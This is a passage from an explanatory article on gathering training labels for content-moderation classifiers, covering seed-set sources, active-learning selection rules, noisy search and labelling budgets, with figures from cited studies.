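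On tweets from the dataset, the same type of classifier had an F1 of 80.5 out of 100. Removing 25 topic words cut this to 74.7, and on the other five datasets the score fell to between 53 and 62. Also, 99% of the racist tweets came from one account and more than 70% of the sexist ones came from two, so a classifier could do well by recognizing three people's writing styles.

Keywords may not have caused all of the drop between datasets. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, compared random and topic-based samples from the same collection. F1 for abusive posts was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic-based ones on Wikipedia comments, and 33.7 and 28.9 on comments from another platform. The source of the text mattered more than the sampling method. But this doesn't explain the football result, which came from the words in one dataset.

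Later work on representative data supports the broader warning. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public hate speech classifiers on 240,000 random tweets from a single day. It measured average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and is 100% for a perfect ranking. The classifiers averaged 40% on academic datasets but 9.4% on the random tweets.

Part of this gap is due to how common violations are in the data. A classifier that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts has a precision of 98% if a third of the posts are violations, as in some keyword samples. On the invented platform, where one post in 1,000 is a violation, its precision would be 7%.

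### User reports and existing classifiers

User reports can reveal violations that nobody thought to search for. *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (Attenberg and Provost, 2009) mentions an advertiser who complained about the web pages where her ad had appeared, and those pages became training data. One report can also lead to more examples. A Wikipedia dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined includes extra comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked after reports of personal attacks, although this again ties the data to particular authors.

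User reports miss posts that nobody reads and posts whose readers all approve, such as abuse inside a group that enjoys it. They also include many acceptable posts, since people may report opinions they dislike or organize campaigns against a user. Reviewers should therefore judge reported posts like any others, without treating the report as a label.

A platform that already has a classifier can judge the posts with the highest scores, but this finds more of what the classifier already catches. Human reviewers agreed with Bluesky's moderation system on 83.7% of a sample of posts it had labelled. On random posts, however, Majumdar and colleagues estimated the system's recall at 12%, while *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports 22%. These samples contained so few violations that a handful of posts could account for the difference. With either recall, a seed set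 made from Bluesky's own labels would leave out the kinds of violation that the system usually misses.

Using several different classifiers reduces this problem. Researchers who test search engines can't read every document to see which are relevant, so they run many engines and judge only the documents that at least one ranks highly. They call this pooling. Rahman and colleagues, in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, applied it to tweets in 2021:

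1. They trained five types of classifier on each of five existing hate speech datasets, which gave 25 classifiers.
2. All 25 scored a large random collection of tweets.
3. Any tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold went into the pool.
4. The researchers drew 4,999 tweets from the pool at random for people to label. They had found that the top-scoring tweets alone were too similar to one another.

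About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, pooling found about 15 without one, whereas a sample restricted to those words would have found none. But the 25 classifiers were all trained on existing datasets, several of them built with keywords, so pooling can't find a kind of hate that none of those datasets contain.

A newer option is to have a language model read the platform's written policy and filter a large random sample. Given Bluesky's policy, the open-weight model Gemma 4 found 67% of the violations among Majumdar and colleagues' random posts. Of the posts it flagged, 42% were violations, and it wrongly flagged about 2.6% of the acceptable posts. If it did equally well on the invented platform, it would flag about 2,700 of 100,000 random posts, including 67 of the 100 violations. Reviewers would then make about 40 judgements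 per violation instead of 1,000. At the speed the researchers measured, this would take 34 hours of computing. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 27 violations, but this method depends much less on a particular word or on old training data.

### Looking near known violations

Once a platform has found a few violations, it can search for similar posts. A program turns each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar content, and retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to those of a known violation. Majumdar and colleagues collected the 1,000 unlabelled Bluesky posts most similar to a set that Bluesky had labelled. People judged 34.6% of the retrieved posts unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts, so finding each violation took about 3 judgements instead of 37.

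This method is quick, and TikTok has used it as a stopgap against new harmful trends, according to *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025). But Zaher, Buisson and Joly (2026) note in *Positive-First Most Ambiguous* that similarity searches often return near-duplicates, which add little to a classifier's training. For example, fifty copies of one scam with different phone numbers are barely more useful than one copy.

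Google can find ads less similar to its starting examples by following chains of similar ads. It wants to catch search ads that become offensive in combination with a query, such as an ad for a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone looking for a dress for an 8-year-old's graduation. The method in *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small set of ads that people have labelled offensive. A program links ads with similar images or landing pages, with stronger links for closer matches, then spreads the offensive label along these links.

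In the standard form of this technique, called label propagation, known offensive ads have a score of 1 and known acceptable ones a score of 0. The algorithm repeatedly sets every other ad's score to the weighted average of its neighbours' scores until the scores stop changing. Suppose ad A is offensive and ad D is acceptable. Ad B has a link of weight 3 to A and a link of weight 1 to C, and C has links of equal weight to B and D. B ends up with a score of 0.86 and C with 0.43. With a threshold of 0.4, C is classed as likely offensive even though it has no direct link to A.

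Google uses the enlarged set to find borderline pairs of queries and ads, among both the ads it has shown and those its filters have rejected. If it used only the ads it had shown, the classifier's training data would lack the violations that the filters already stop. People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a smaller, faster one. In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with Google's earlier model. Both the graph and the larger model's labels contributed to that reduction, so it doesn't show how much the mining contributed.

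### Asking people to search or write

Reviewers can also look for violations themselves, using a search engine and their own knowledge. Attenberg and Provost worked on this for AdSafe Media, a company that rated web pages for advertisers. Some of the content its customers wanted to avoid appeared on between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million. Their 2010 paper, *Why label when you can search?*, argues for searching for such rare examples instead of labelling pages to find them.

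One study compared having people search for examples with having them label examples chosen either at random or by the classifier, which is called active learning. The searchers supplied equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Across six collections of text, searching generally improved the classifier much faster than labelling did. When the researchers made positives as rare as one in 10,000, neither random sampling nor active learning could reliably find any in 10,000 attempts.

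Searching takes longer per example, so the researchers also worked out when it stops being worthwhile. On a collection of newsgroup posts, the two approaches broke even when finding one example cost as much as labelling about eight. In their commercial work, they had found several hundred examples, each at only about twice the cost of an ordinary label. On the invented platform, if finding a violation took twice as long as labelling a post, it would take one minute, and finding 100 would take 100 minutes. Even if it took eight times as long, finding 100 would take less than seven hours, compared with 833 hours of random sampling.

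The experiment probably made searching look more effective than it is, because the researchers simulated it by drawing at random from examples they already knew to be positive. Real people find the violations they can imagine, and a search engine shows them the most obvious ones first. Attenberg and Provost suggest steering people away from cases the classifier already recognizes. A platform could do this by showing searchers the classifier's score for each post they find and asking for violations that the classifier rates as safe.

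Rahman and colleagues mention that reviewers could also write the first examples. A language model can now produce hundreds in minutes, including violations of a new rule that nobody has broken yet. But its examples may lack the slang, misspellings and private jokes of real users, and a classifier trained on them might learn to recognize the model's style instead of the violation. It seems safer to search for real posts similar to the invented examples, and to train on the ones that reviewers confirm are violations. If the search finds nothing, the examples may be unrealistic, or that kind of violation may not occur on the platform.

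### Putting the seed set together

Because each source misses different violations, a platform should combine several. The invented platform might split 1,000 judgements roughly equally among posts from keyword searches, reports, classifier scores, similarity searches and reviewers' own searches. If a quarter of these posts were violations, it would have 250 examples, compared with one from 1,000 random posts. The platform should also limit how many posts come from any one keyword or author. If an innocent word such as "football" appears mostly in violations, Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding random posts that contain it.

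The platform should also record how it found each post, including the keyword or known violation that led to it. It can then train a classifier on posts from all but one source and test it on posts from the source it left out. If a classifier trained without user reports catches only a fifth of the reported violations, the other sources probably all miss some kinds of violations that users report. The records also help later, when the platform weights its sample to estimate prevalence.

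Finally, it should set aside a small random sample and never train on it. This is necessary because, as *Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* describes, searching improves a classifier quickly when positives are rare but biases estimates of how well the classifier works. On the invented platform, 500 random posts would take about four hours to judge and would probably contain no violations, so they would be almost useless for estimating recall. They would still show whether the classifier flags too many posts. If it flagged 5 of the 500, it would flag about 10,000 posts a day, and at least 9,000 of those would be acceptable.

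## Choosing which items to judge next

Once the invented platform has a seed set, it can train a first classifier and use its predictions to decide which posts reviewers see next. This is active learning. It usually runs as a loop, much as MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of lecture notes, describes:

1. Train a classifier on the labels collected so far.
2. Use it to score the unlabelled posts in the pool.
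3. Apply a selection rule to the scores and pick a batch of posts.
4. Ask reviewers to judge the batch.
5. Add their answers to the labels and train the classifier again.

Suppose the platform has used 1,000 judgements on its seed set and 500 on a random sample for checking. With the remaining 3,500, it could run the loop 35 times in batches of 100. Smaller batches would make each choice better informed, but the platform would have to retrain more often, and its reviewers might have to wait while it did.

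Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, shows the potential gain from choosing which items to label, using 400 points that form two overlapping clouds. A classifier trained on 30 random points put 70% of the others in the right cloud. A classifier that chose its own 30 points, always near its current dividing line, got 90% right. The gain was smaller on real newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, where 30 chosen labels gave 81% accuracy and 30 random ones gave 73%. Both examples had equal numbers of each class, which makes them much easier than finding one violation in a thousand posts.

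### Twenty questions

In the best case, active learning needs very few judgements. Suppose the million posts were already sorted from mildest to worst, and reviewers always answered consistently. The platform would first ask about post number 500,000. If the answer is "keep", every milder post can stay up too, and the cut-off must lie in the worse half, so the platform would next ask about post number 750,000. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off. Since 1,000 posts are violations, the first nine answers would be "keep" and the tenth would be "remove". Twenty halvings are enough to find the exact cut-off, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Judging 5,000 random posts would typically narrow the cut-off only to a range of about 400 posts.

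Now suppose that each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. A single wrong answer sends this search into the wrong half for good, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row is only about 1%. The platform has to ask more questions, and information theory gives the number. A reliable yes-or-no answer carries up to one bit. If answers are wrong with probability p, the errors destroy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

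bits of it. For p = 0.2, H(p) is 0.722, which leaves 0.278 bits per answer. Finding one position among a million takes about 20 bits, so the platform needs about 20 ÷ 0.278 = 72 questions. According to *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022), this number is both necessary and sufficient on average, apart from terms that matter less as the number of items grows. The same formula gives the number of digits needed to send a message over a noisy line. Here the message is the position of the cut-off, and each answer is one digit.

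To get close to 72, the platform keeps a probability for every possible position of the cut-off, starting with all positions equally likely. It asks about the post that splits the total probability in half. If the answer is "keep", it multiplies the probability of every position above that post by 1.6 and of every position below it by 0.4. A wrong answer moves probability in the wrong direction, but later answers can move it back.

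Being confident in the result takes some extra questions. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) quotes a bound for a method from 1974. With a million posts and 20% errors, the bound is about 94 questions on average for a 95% chance of success, and about 103 for a 99% chance. A platform that instead repeated every question of the simple search and took the majority answer would need to ask each one 19 times, or 380 questions in total, for about a 97% chance of success.

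### Why real posts are harder

Reviewers don't make errors at a constant rate. They seldom hesitate over a holiday photo or a death threat, but half of them may answer "remove" for a mild insult close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable posts. Most of the questions in a search for that line are about posts like this. Gretta and Price compare the search to finding the dose of a poison that kills half of a population, where the results are least predictable close to the answer. If reviewers were wrong 45% of the time, each answer would provide only 0.007 bits of information, and the search would take about 2,760 questions.

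An approximate line is enough for the platform, because if reviewers can hardly tell two neighbouring posts apart, it matters little which side of the line each is on. Gretta and Price therefore study a search that stops at any point where the share of "remove" answers is close enough to a target. If any share between 40% and 60% is acceptable, the main term of their bound is about 690 questions.

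A bigger problem is that nobody has sorted the posts, and a single order may not exist. Threats, nude photographs and scams are different kinds of post, each with its own line between acceptable and forbidden. Suppose there were 50 kinds, each with 20,000 posts in perfect order. If 20% of answers were wrong, the platform would need about 51 questions for each kind, or 2,570 in total. It would also have to know which kind each post belonged to. In practice, a classifier describes each post with hundreds of numbers, so the line becomes a surface in a space with hundreds of dimensions. An answer about one part of the surface gives little information about distant parts. The platform can't neatly halve the remaining possibilities with each question, so it needs a rule of thumb for choosing posts.

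### Uncertainty and disagreement

The simplest and most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which picks the posts whose predicted probability of violation is closest to one half. With more than two possible outcomes, there are several versions of the rule, and they can pick different posts. Suppose a platform can keep, restrict or remove a post:

| | Keep | Restrict | Remove | 1 minus highest probability | Gap between top two | Entropy |
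|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 bits |
| Post B | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.57 bits |

Least-confidence sampling picks the post whose most likely outcome has the lowest probability, which is post B. Margin sampling picks the post with the smallest gap between the two most likely outcomes, which is post A. Entropy sampling picks the post whose probabilities are most spread out, which is post B. Settles found that no rule consistently performed best in published comparisons. With only two outcomes, all three rules pick the same posts.

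A classifier may predict a probability of 50% because reviewers are split over similar posts, in which case another label adds little, or because it was trained on too few similar posts, in which case a label could add a lot. Query by committee tries to separate these cases. The platform trains several classifiers on the same labels, for example on different random subsets, and picks the posts on which they disagree most. If two classifiers both predict 50%, the platform skips the post. If one predicts 5% and the other 95%, the average is still 50%, but the correct label would show that one of them is badly wrong. Settles reports that committees of two or three classifiers have worked well.

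A version that needs less computation, known as BALD, runs one neural network several times with random parts switched off and picks the posts whose predictions vary most. Meta similarly selects examples on which a model's own predictions disagree.

Ideally, the platform would directly measure how much labelling each post would improve the classifier. For every candidate post, it would train one classifier as if the answer were "remove" and another as if it were "keep", and estimate how many errors each would make on the rest of the pool. With a million candidates, that means two million training runs to choose a single post. Researchers who use this method therefore check only a sample of candidates or take shortcuts in the training.

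Committees of classifiers, like uncertainty sampling, can miss kinds of violation that are absent from the seed set. If the seed set contains no threats, classifiers trained on it may all label a threat as safe.

### Diversity and unfamiliar posts

Near-duplicates are a problem here too, since the 100 most uncertain posts may include 60 copies of the same joke. Diversity-based rules reduce this repetition by choosing posts that differ from each other. The best known, Core-Set, repeatedly picks the post whose nearest labelled or already chosen post is farthest away. Suppose there is a labelled post at position 0 on a line and unlabelled posts at 1, 2, 9 and 10. Core-Set first picks the post at 10. It then picks the post at 2, which is 2 away from the nearest labelled or chosen post, while the posts at 1 and 9 are each only 1 away.

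Other rules combine diversity with the classifier's predictions. BADGE picks a varied set of posts that would each change the classifier a lot. Contrastive active learning picks posts that resemble labelled ones but get different predictions.

Discriminative active learning selects posts that differ from those already labelled. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones, and picks the posts this classifier most confidently identifies as unlabelled. The second classifier takes the main classifier's internal representation of each post as input, but not its prediction. If the labelled posts include insults and recipes but no threats, the second classifier should identify a threat as unlabelled even when the main classifier rates it as safe. To keep the batch varied, Silcock and Löwe picked five comments at a time and then retrained the second classifier as though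 those five were already labelled.

On the invented platform, 99.9% of posts are acceptable, including most of the unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who looks for unfamiliar posts could therefore spend hours on poems, chess notation and rare languages without seeing a violation.

### Good results on common abuse

For years, the evidence from abuse detection favoured uncertainty sampling. In *Is More Data Better?*, Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022) hid the labels on a set of labelled Wikipedia comments and tweets, and revealed each label only when the program selected that item. Each pool had 20,000 items, of which 5%, 10% or 50% were abusive. The program started with 20 items found with the help of keywords and added 50 at a time. Uncertainty sampling did better than two diversity-based rules and random selection. With a small pretrained language model, it took 170 to 300 labels to reach 90% of the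 best score from training on all 20,000.

When 5% of the Wikipedia comments were abusive, a classifier trained on labels for at most 2,000 chosen comments reached an F1 of 0.855, compared with 0.807 for one trained on the whole pool. The chosen comments included a much larger share of abuse than the pool, which probably helped.

The choice of items accounts for only part of this reduction in labels. On the Wikipedia comments with 10% abuse, random selection needed about 320 labels to reach the 90% mark, compared with 170 for uncertainty sampling. Most of the reduction from 20,000 therefore came from the pretrained model, which needs few examples however they are chosen.

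The 90% mark is also easier to reach than it sounds. Kirk and colleagues averaged the F1 for abusive items with the F1 for acceptable ones, which is close to 1 when abuse is rare. At 5% abuse, a classifier could reach the mark with an F1 for abuse of about 0.5, compared with about 0.63 for one trained on all the data.

This experiment is limited evidence about the invented platform for three reasons. Even the rarest abuse in the experiment was 50 times as common as the platform's violations. Overall F1 can't show whether the classifier missed a whole kind of abuse. And the researchers counted labels rather than time, although they acknowledge that the items hardest for a model to classify may also take people longer to judge and distress them more.

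### Rare hate speech and a biased seed set

Silcock and Löwe tested the same kind of small language model in October 2026 under conditions closer to real moderation. Their main test used 31,587 social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against a religious group. The seed set contained 50 hateful comments, all against Muslims, and 50 others. Each selection rule then added ten batches of 100, bringing the total to 1,100 labels. They repeated every test 25 times and measured how much hate speech the final classifier found, separately for Muslims and for the religions missing from the seed set.

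They ran a similar test on news articles. The classifier had to find world news and sports, which together made up 1% of the articles, but the seed set had no examples of sports.

| Selection rule | Hate speech found, omitted religions | Hate speech found, Muslims | F1, hate speech | Sports articles found | F1, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 49% | 0.13 | 56% | 0.41 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 2% | 10% | 0.06 | 90% | 0.73 |
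| BALD | 9% | 23% | 0.10 | 87% | 0.68 |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% | 0.10 | 90% | 0.69 |
| BADGE | 10% | 22% | 0.12 | 91% | 0.71 |
| Contrastive | 14% | 20% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.70 |
| Discriminative | 55% | 53% | 0.16 | 91% | 0.63 |

Uncertainty sampling had the best F1 on news and the worst on hate speech. On hate speech, discriminative active learning found more than three times as much of the omitted material as random sampling did. The test set contained 63 hateful comments about the omitted religions, so the 55% is about 35 comments and the 2% is about one.

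Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to gaps in the seed set, which left the classifier confident that the kinds of hatred missing from the set were acceptable. The selections partly support this explanation. Religions omitted from the seed set were the subject of 64% of the hateful comments in the pool. They were the subject of 39% of the hateful comments that uncertainty sampling picked (27 of 69) and 93% of those that discriminative active learning picked (94 of 101).

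But this can't be the whole explanation. Random sampling would have picked only about ten hateful comments, far fewer than uncertainty sampling, and still produced a better classifier. Uncertainty sampling also did badly when the seed set covered all the religions, finding 5% of the hate speech while random sampling found 35%. Training mostly on confusing comments may have made the classifier less likely to flag any comment. If so, a lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it would.

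Even the best rule produced a classifier too imprecise to remove posts automatically. Precision on hate speech was below 0.2 for every rule, so at least four out of five flagged comments were acceptable. A classifier with a precision of 0.2 and the same recall as discriminative active learning would wrongly flag about 3% of acceptable comments in this test, which would be 30,000 posts a day on the invented platform.

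The evidence comes from one small classifier, one budget and two datasets, and the seed set mattered in only one of the datasets. A real keyword search would rarely produce a seed set as skewed as one with a single religion. Violations are also 13 times rarer on the invented platform than in the test. This could especially hurt discriminative active learning, because a larger share of unfamiliar posts would be acceptable.

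Silcock and Löwe suggest that results differ between the datasets because the classifier separates the two classes better in news than in hate speech. On news, 50–60% of the unlabelled articles it flagged were flagged correctly, so a few sports articles were enough for it to learn the topic. On hate speech, the figure was around 10%. A platform can estimate this figure in 25 minutes by judging 50 of the posts its own classifier flags. If half are violations, uncertainty sampling is probably safe, but if only five are, the platform should judge more unfamiliar posts.

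### Favouring likely violations

When violations are rare, most posts with a predicted probability near one half turn out to be acceptable. Zaher and colleagues proposed a rule in 2026 that prefers the violation side of the line. They call it Positive-First Most Ambiguous. If p is the predicted probability, a post's score is

1 − |0.5 − p| if p is at least 0.5, and p otherwise,

and the program picks the posts with the highest scores. It therefore starts just above one half, works up towards certainty, and turns to posts below one half only when it runs out of others. For four posts with probabilities of 0.20, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95, the order would be:

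| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Most likely violations first | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Positive-first | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The researchers tested the rule on three image collections. Each search started with one image of the wanted class and five other images, and the program then received ten labels at a time, up to 250. To measure variety, they divided each class into 32 groups of similar images and counted the groups from which the program had found at least one image. On a collection where half of the classes made up less than 0.06% of the images, the positive-first rule covered 84% of the groups, compared with 80% for uncertainty sampling and 78% for picking the most likely matches. On photographs of plants, it was barely ahead of uncertainty sampling, at 68.4% against 67.8%.

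The two rules differed more noticeably in which images people had to look at. On two of the three collections, more than 80% of the images selected by the positive-first rule belonged to the wanted class, while uncertainty sampling mostly selected images that didn't. This is a clear improvement for someone searching for photographs of birds. In content moderation, the platform would find more violations for the same money, but moderators would see much more abuse per hour.

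The same experiments contradict Silcock and Löwe's findings on discriminative active learning. On one collection, this method covered 10% of the groups, compared with 11% for random selection and 90% for uncertainty sampling. The difference in set-up may explain the conflict. Zaher and colleagues kept the description of each image fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, so an image could differ from the labelled ones in thousands of irrelevant ways. Silcock and Löwe retrained the whole language model after every batch, which may have made its descriptions emphasize features related to hate speech. Object classes are also easier to separate than hate speech, and uncertainty sampling also had a better F1 than discriminative active learning on the easy news task.

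The positive-first rule does nothing to find kinds of violation that the classifier rates as safe, because it puts a threat with a predicted probability of 1% near the end of the queue.

### Google's few hundred expert labels

Google has used active learning to find unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe the process on the company's research blog:

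1. A language model gets a description of clickbait and labels a large number of ads as clickbait or harmless.
2. A program groups similar ads, separately for the two labels.
3. Where a clickbait group overlaps with a harmless group, the program finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts judge these pairs. If there are too many, the program gives priority to pairs that cover more of the range of ads.
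5. The platform randomly splits the experts' labels into two parts. It trains the model on one part and tests it on the other.
6. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

The method combines uncertainty with diversity. If two nearly identical ads have opposite labels, either the boundary between allowed and disallowed ads falls between them or the model has made a mistake, and an expert can say which. Taking pairs from many groups keeps the batch varied.

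Krause and Chang compared models trained on these labels with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. They used two tasks and two small language models, and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, the version of kappa for two reviewers.

| Agreement (kappa) | Simpler task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
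| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Same model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Same model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |

The experts labelled about 400 training ads for the simpler task and 250 for the harder one. The larger model improved a lot with these labels. The smaller model did as well with only a few hundred expert labels as it did with crowd labels, but no better. Neither model agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with each other.

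The experiment changed several things at once. The selected ads had labels from experts instead of crowd workers, and about 40% of them were violations, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labeled ads. No model was trained on expert labels for random ads or on crowd labels for the selected ads, so we can't tell how much the selection helped. Krause and Chang stress the quality of the labels. In their experience, experts have to agree with a kappa above 0.8 for the method to beat crowd labels reliably.

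The test may also have favoured the selected labels, because the test ads came from the same selection process as the training ads. A model helped to choose those ads, so they are not a representative sample of what a platform receives.

The number of training labels in this experiment fell by a factor of between 220 and 400. The "10,000x" in the title refers instead to Google's production systems, which use bigger models. According to the post, some of these systems need up to 10,000 times less data with no loss of quality, but it gives no data on them. The count of training labels also excludes the test ads, about 250 for the simpler task and 150 for the harder one. If two experts judged every ad, the simpler task took about 1,300 judgements. That would fit within the invented platform's budget, but would use a quarter of it on one kind of violation.

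### When the answers mislead the program

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) used simulated people to study what happens when a program chooses its questions based on unreliable answers. Each simulated person compared pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, by weighting each feature and adding up the results. The program had up to 50 questions to learn the weights. The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning. A simple method asked about the pair closest to its current dividing line, and a Bayesian method asked the question whose answer was expected to be most informative.

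In the first test, the simulated people changed their minds partway through. Some began to consider only one feature, some began to consider more, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the Bayesian method usually recovered. In one case where the change came after ten questions, it was ahead of random questions again within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes did worse. Both methods kept choosing questions to refine a view the person no longer held.

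Active learning also lost its advantage over random questions when the program's model of the person was badly wrong. The program assumed that people add up weights, but some of the simulated people followed if-then rules, gave a feature more weight when another was present, or used information that the program didn't have. It therefore chose the questions that would have been most informative if its model had been correct. Moderation has all of these mismatches. For example, a reviewer may accept "you idiot" between friends and remove it between strangers, so the decision depends on the words and the relationship together, and a classifier that sees only the text has no information about the relationship.

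The effect of noisy answers depended on where the noise came from. In one version, people had stable weights but made mistakes, mostly when two cases were close. The Bayesian method still did better than choosing questions at random, even with a lot of noise. In the other version, people's weights varied from one question to the next, and active learning gave almost no benefit.

Real people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Keswani and colleagues cite a study of kidney allocation in which participants repeated some comparisons across several daily sessions. For certain comparisons, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's own usual answer. Answers varied more on comparisons that people found difficult, which are often the ones that active learning selects.

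The simulations used at most 15 features and 50 questions, whereas the invented platform has thousands of judgements and a far more flexible classifier. Their results probably apply best to a filter for one user, who answers few questions and may be working out their own view while answering. Professional reviewers applying a detailed policy should be more consistent. Even so, besides discarding practice answers, a platform could easily give recent answers more weight than old ones, as Keswani and colleagues suggest.

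### Combining the rules

Since no rule did best everywhere, a platform could divide each batch between two of them. Half could be likely violations close to the boundary, which help locate it more precisely for known kinds of violation, and half could be unfamiliar posts, which might reveal new kinds. Silcock and Löwe tested a related mixture, which applied discriminative active learning separately to the comments that the classifier flagged and to those it didn't, and took half of the batch from each. On hate speech, this gave the highest F1 of any rule, 0.18. It found 37% of the material about the omitted religions, less than the 55% that discriminative active learning found alone but more than twice what random sampling found.

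For each half of the batch, the platform should track how often a reviewer sees a kind of violation that the labels didn't yet include. This is a better measure than the number of violations found, because uncertainty sampling found 69 hateful comments in that experiment and still produced the worst classifier. If the unfamiliar half turns up nothing new in five batches, the platform has used 250 judgements, or about two hours, and can fill most of the next batches with the kind of items in the other half.

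Scoring a million posts after every batch also takes computing time. MIT's lecture notes describe a shortcut that scores only the nearest neighbours of labelled posts, which makes the loop practical even for billions of items. The shortcut suits the half of the batch that refines known kinds of violation. For the other half, the platform should score a fresh random sample of the pool, because a new kind of violation may not be close to anything reviewers have judged.

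## Dividing a fixed budget among items, reviewers and models

So far, each judgement on the invented platform has taken 30 seconds and covered a different post. The platform can instead ask five people about the same post, pay experts who take much longer, or have a language model label most posts for a fraction of a cent each. Each option changes how many posts the budget covers and how many of the labels are right.

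### What a judgement costs

Thirty seconds per judgement is realistic for a crowd worker. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) gives figures of 7.78 hours and $130 for having one worker answer five yes-or-no questions about each of 1,000 election posts, or 28 seconds and 13 cents per post. At that price, 5,000 judgements would cost $650.

Judging a short comment can cost less than judging a video. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid six people £9 an hour to judge whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. With fees, this came to $416 for about 8,150 judgements, or 5 cents each. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) report that professional reviewers cost $974 for 1,500 videos, or 65 cents per video, although the reviewers watched at most the first minute of each.

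Unusable answers raise the price of each usable example. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) paid 41 crowd workers but had to discard the answers of 23, which raised the price of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students were cheaper, at $68.75 per 100.

The main drawback of using experts is often delay. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta gets expert labels. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then train expert reviewers, which takes about two months. Trained reviewers produce a few hundred labels a week. These often need several rounds of correction, and each round adds several weeks. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and raises the cost of labelling at least tenfold. The number of labels also grows about tenfold,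 so the cost per label does not seem to fall as more are collected.

If the invented platform's experts produced 300 labels a week, 5,000 labels would take 17 weeks. Including training, the work would take about six months before any corrections, and the platform might well have changed its rules by then. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the weekly figure is for one person or a team. If it is for one person working full time, each label takes about eight minutes, and the platform's 42 hours would be enough for only about 300 labels.

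Harm to reviewers is harder to express in money. Hakimi and colleagues cite documented psychological risks from prolonged exposure to hostile content, but they compare methods by monetary cost because it is the easiest to measure. A platform can at least count how many violating posts each reviewer sees. Reviewers who judged 5,000 random posts would see about five violations, compared with 1,250 if a quarter of the posts were violations, as in the seed set. The platform may therefore want to cap the number of violations each person sees as well as total spending. Hakimi and colleagues warned their reviewers about the content beforehand and let them stop at any time without losing pay.

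### Many posts once or fewer posts several times

Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. Three reviewers reach the right majority verdict if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

In general, for an odd number n of reviewers who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2,

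where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k reviewers are right. With 5,000 judgements, the platform could choose among these options:

| Judgements per post | Posts covered | Labels that are right | Number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 80.0% | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,667 | 89.6% | 173 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 94.2% | 58 |

The benefit of collecting more votes per item depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right only 68% of the time. With reviewers who are right 90% of the time, a majority vote of three already reaches 97%, so further votes can add little.

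If reviewers differ in skill, using only the best one may be a better use of the budget. A majority vote of three people with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% is right 90.2% of the time, which is hardly better than the most accurate person alone and costs three times as much.

Labelling the same examples again makes their labels more accurate but leaves less of the budget for new examples. A classifier with few examples mainly needs more variety, but once extra examples stop helping much, wrong labels become the bigger obstacle. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested this trade-off on 12 datasets with known answers, flipping some labels at random to imitate reviewers' mistakes and training classifiers on the results. In a dataset about mushrooms, with 100 examples to start from and reviewers who were right 60% of the time, buying more labels for the same examples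 worked better than buying new examples. With 50 examples and reviewers who were right 80% of the time, new examples worked better. The other datasets gave similar results.

Repeated labelling looked even better when the examples themselves cost money. When an example cost three times as much as a label and reviewers were right 60% of the time, on all 12 datasets buying five labels per example did at least as well as buying one. This advantage doesn't carry over to a platform, which gets a million posts a day for free.

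### Which posts deserve a second opinion

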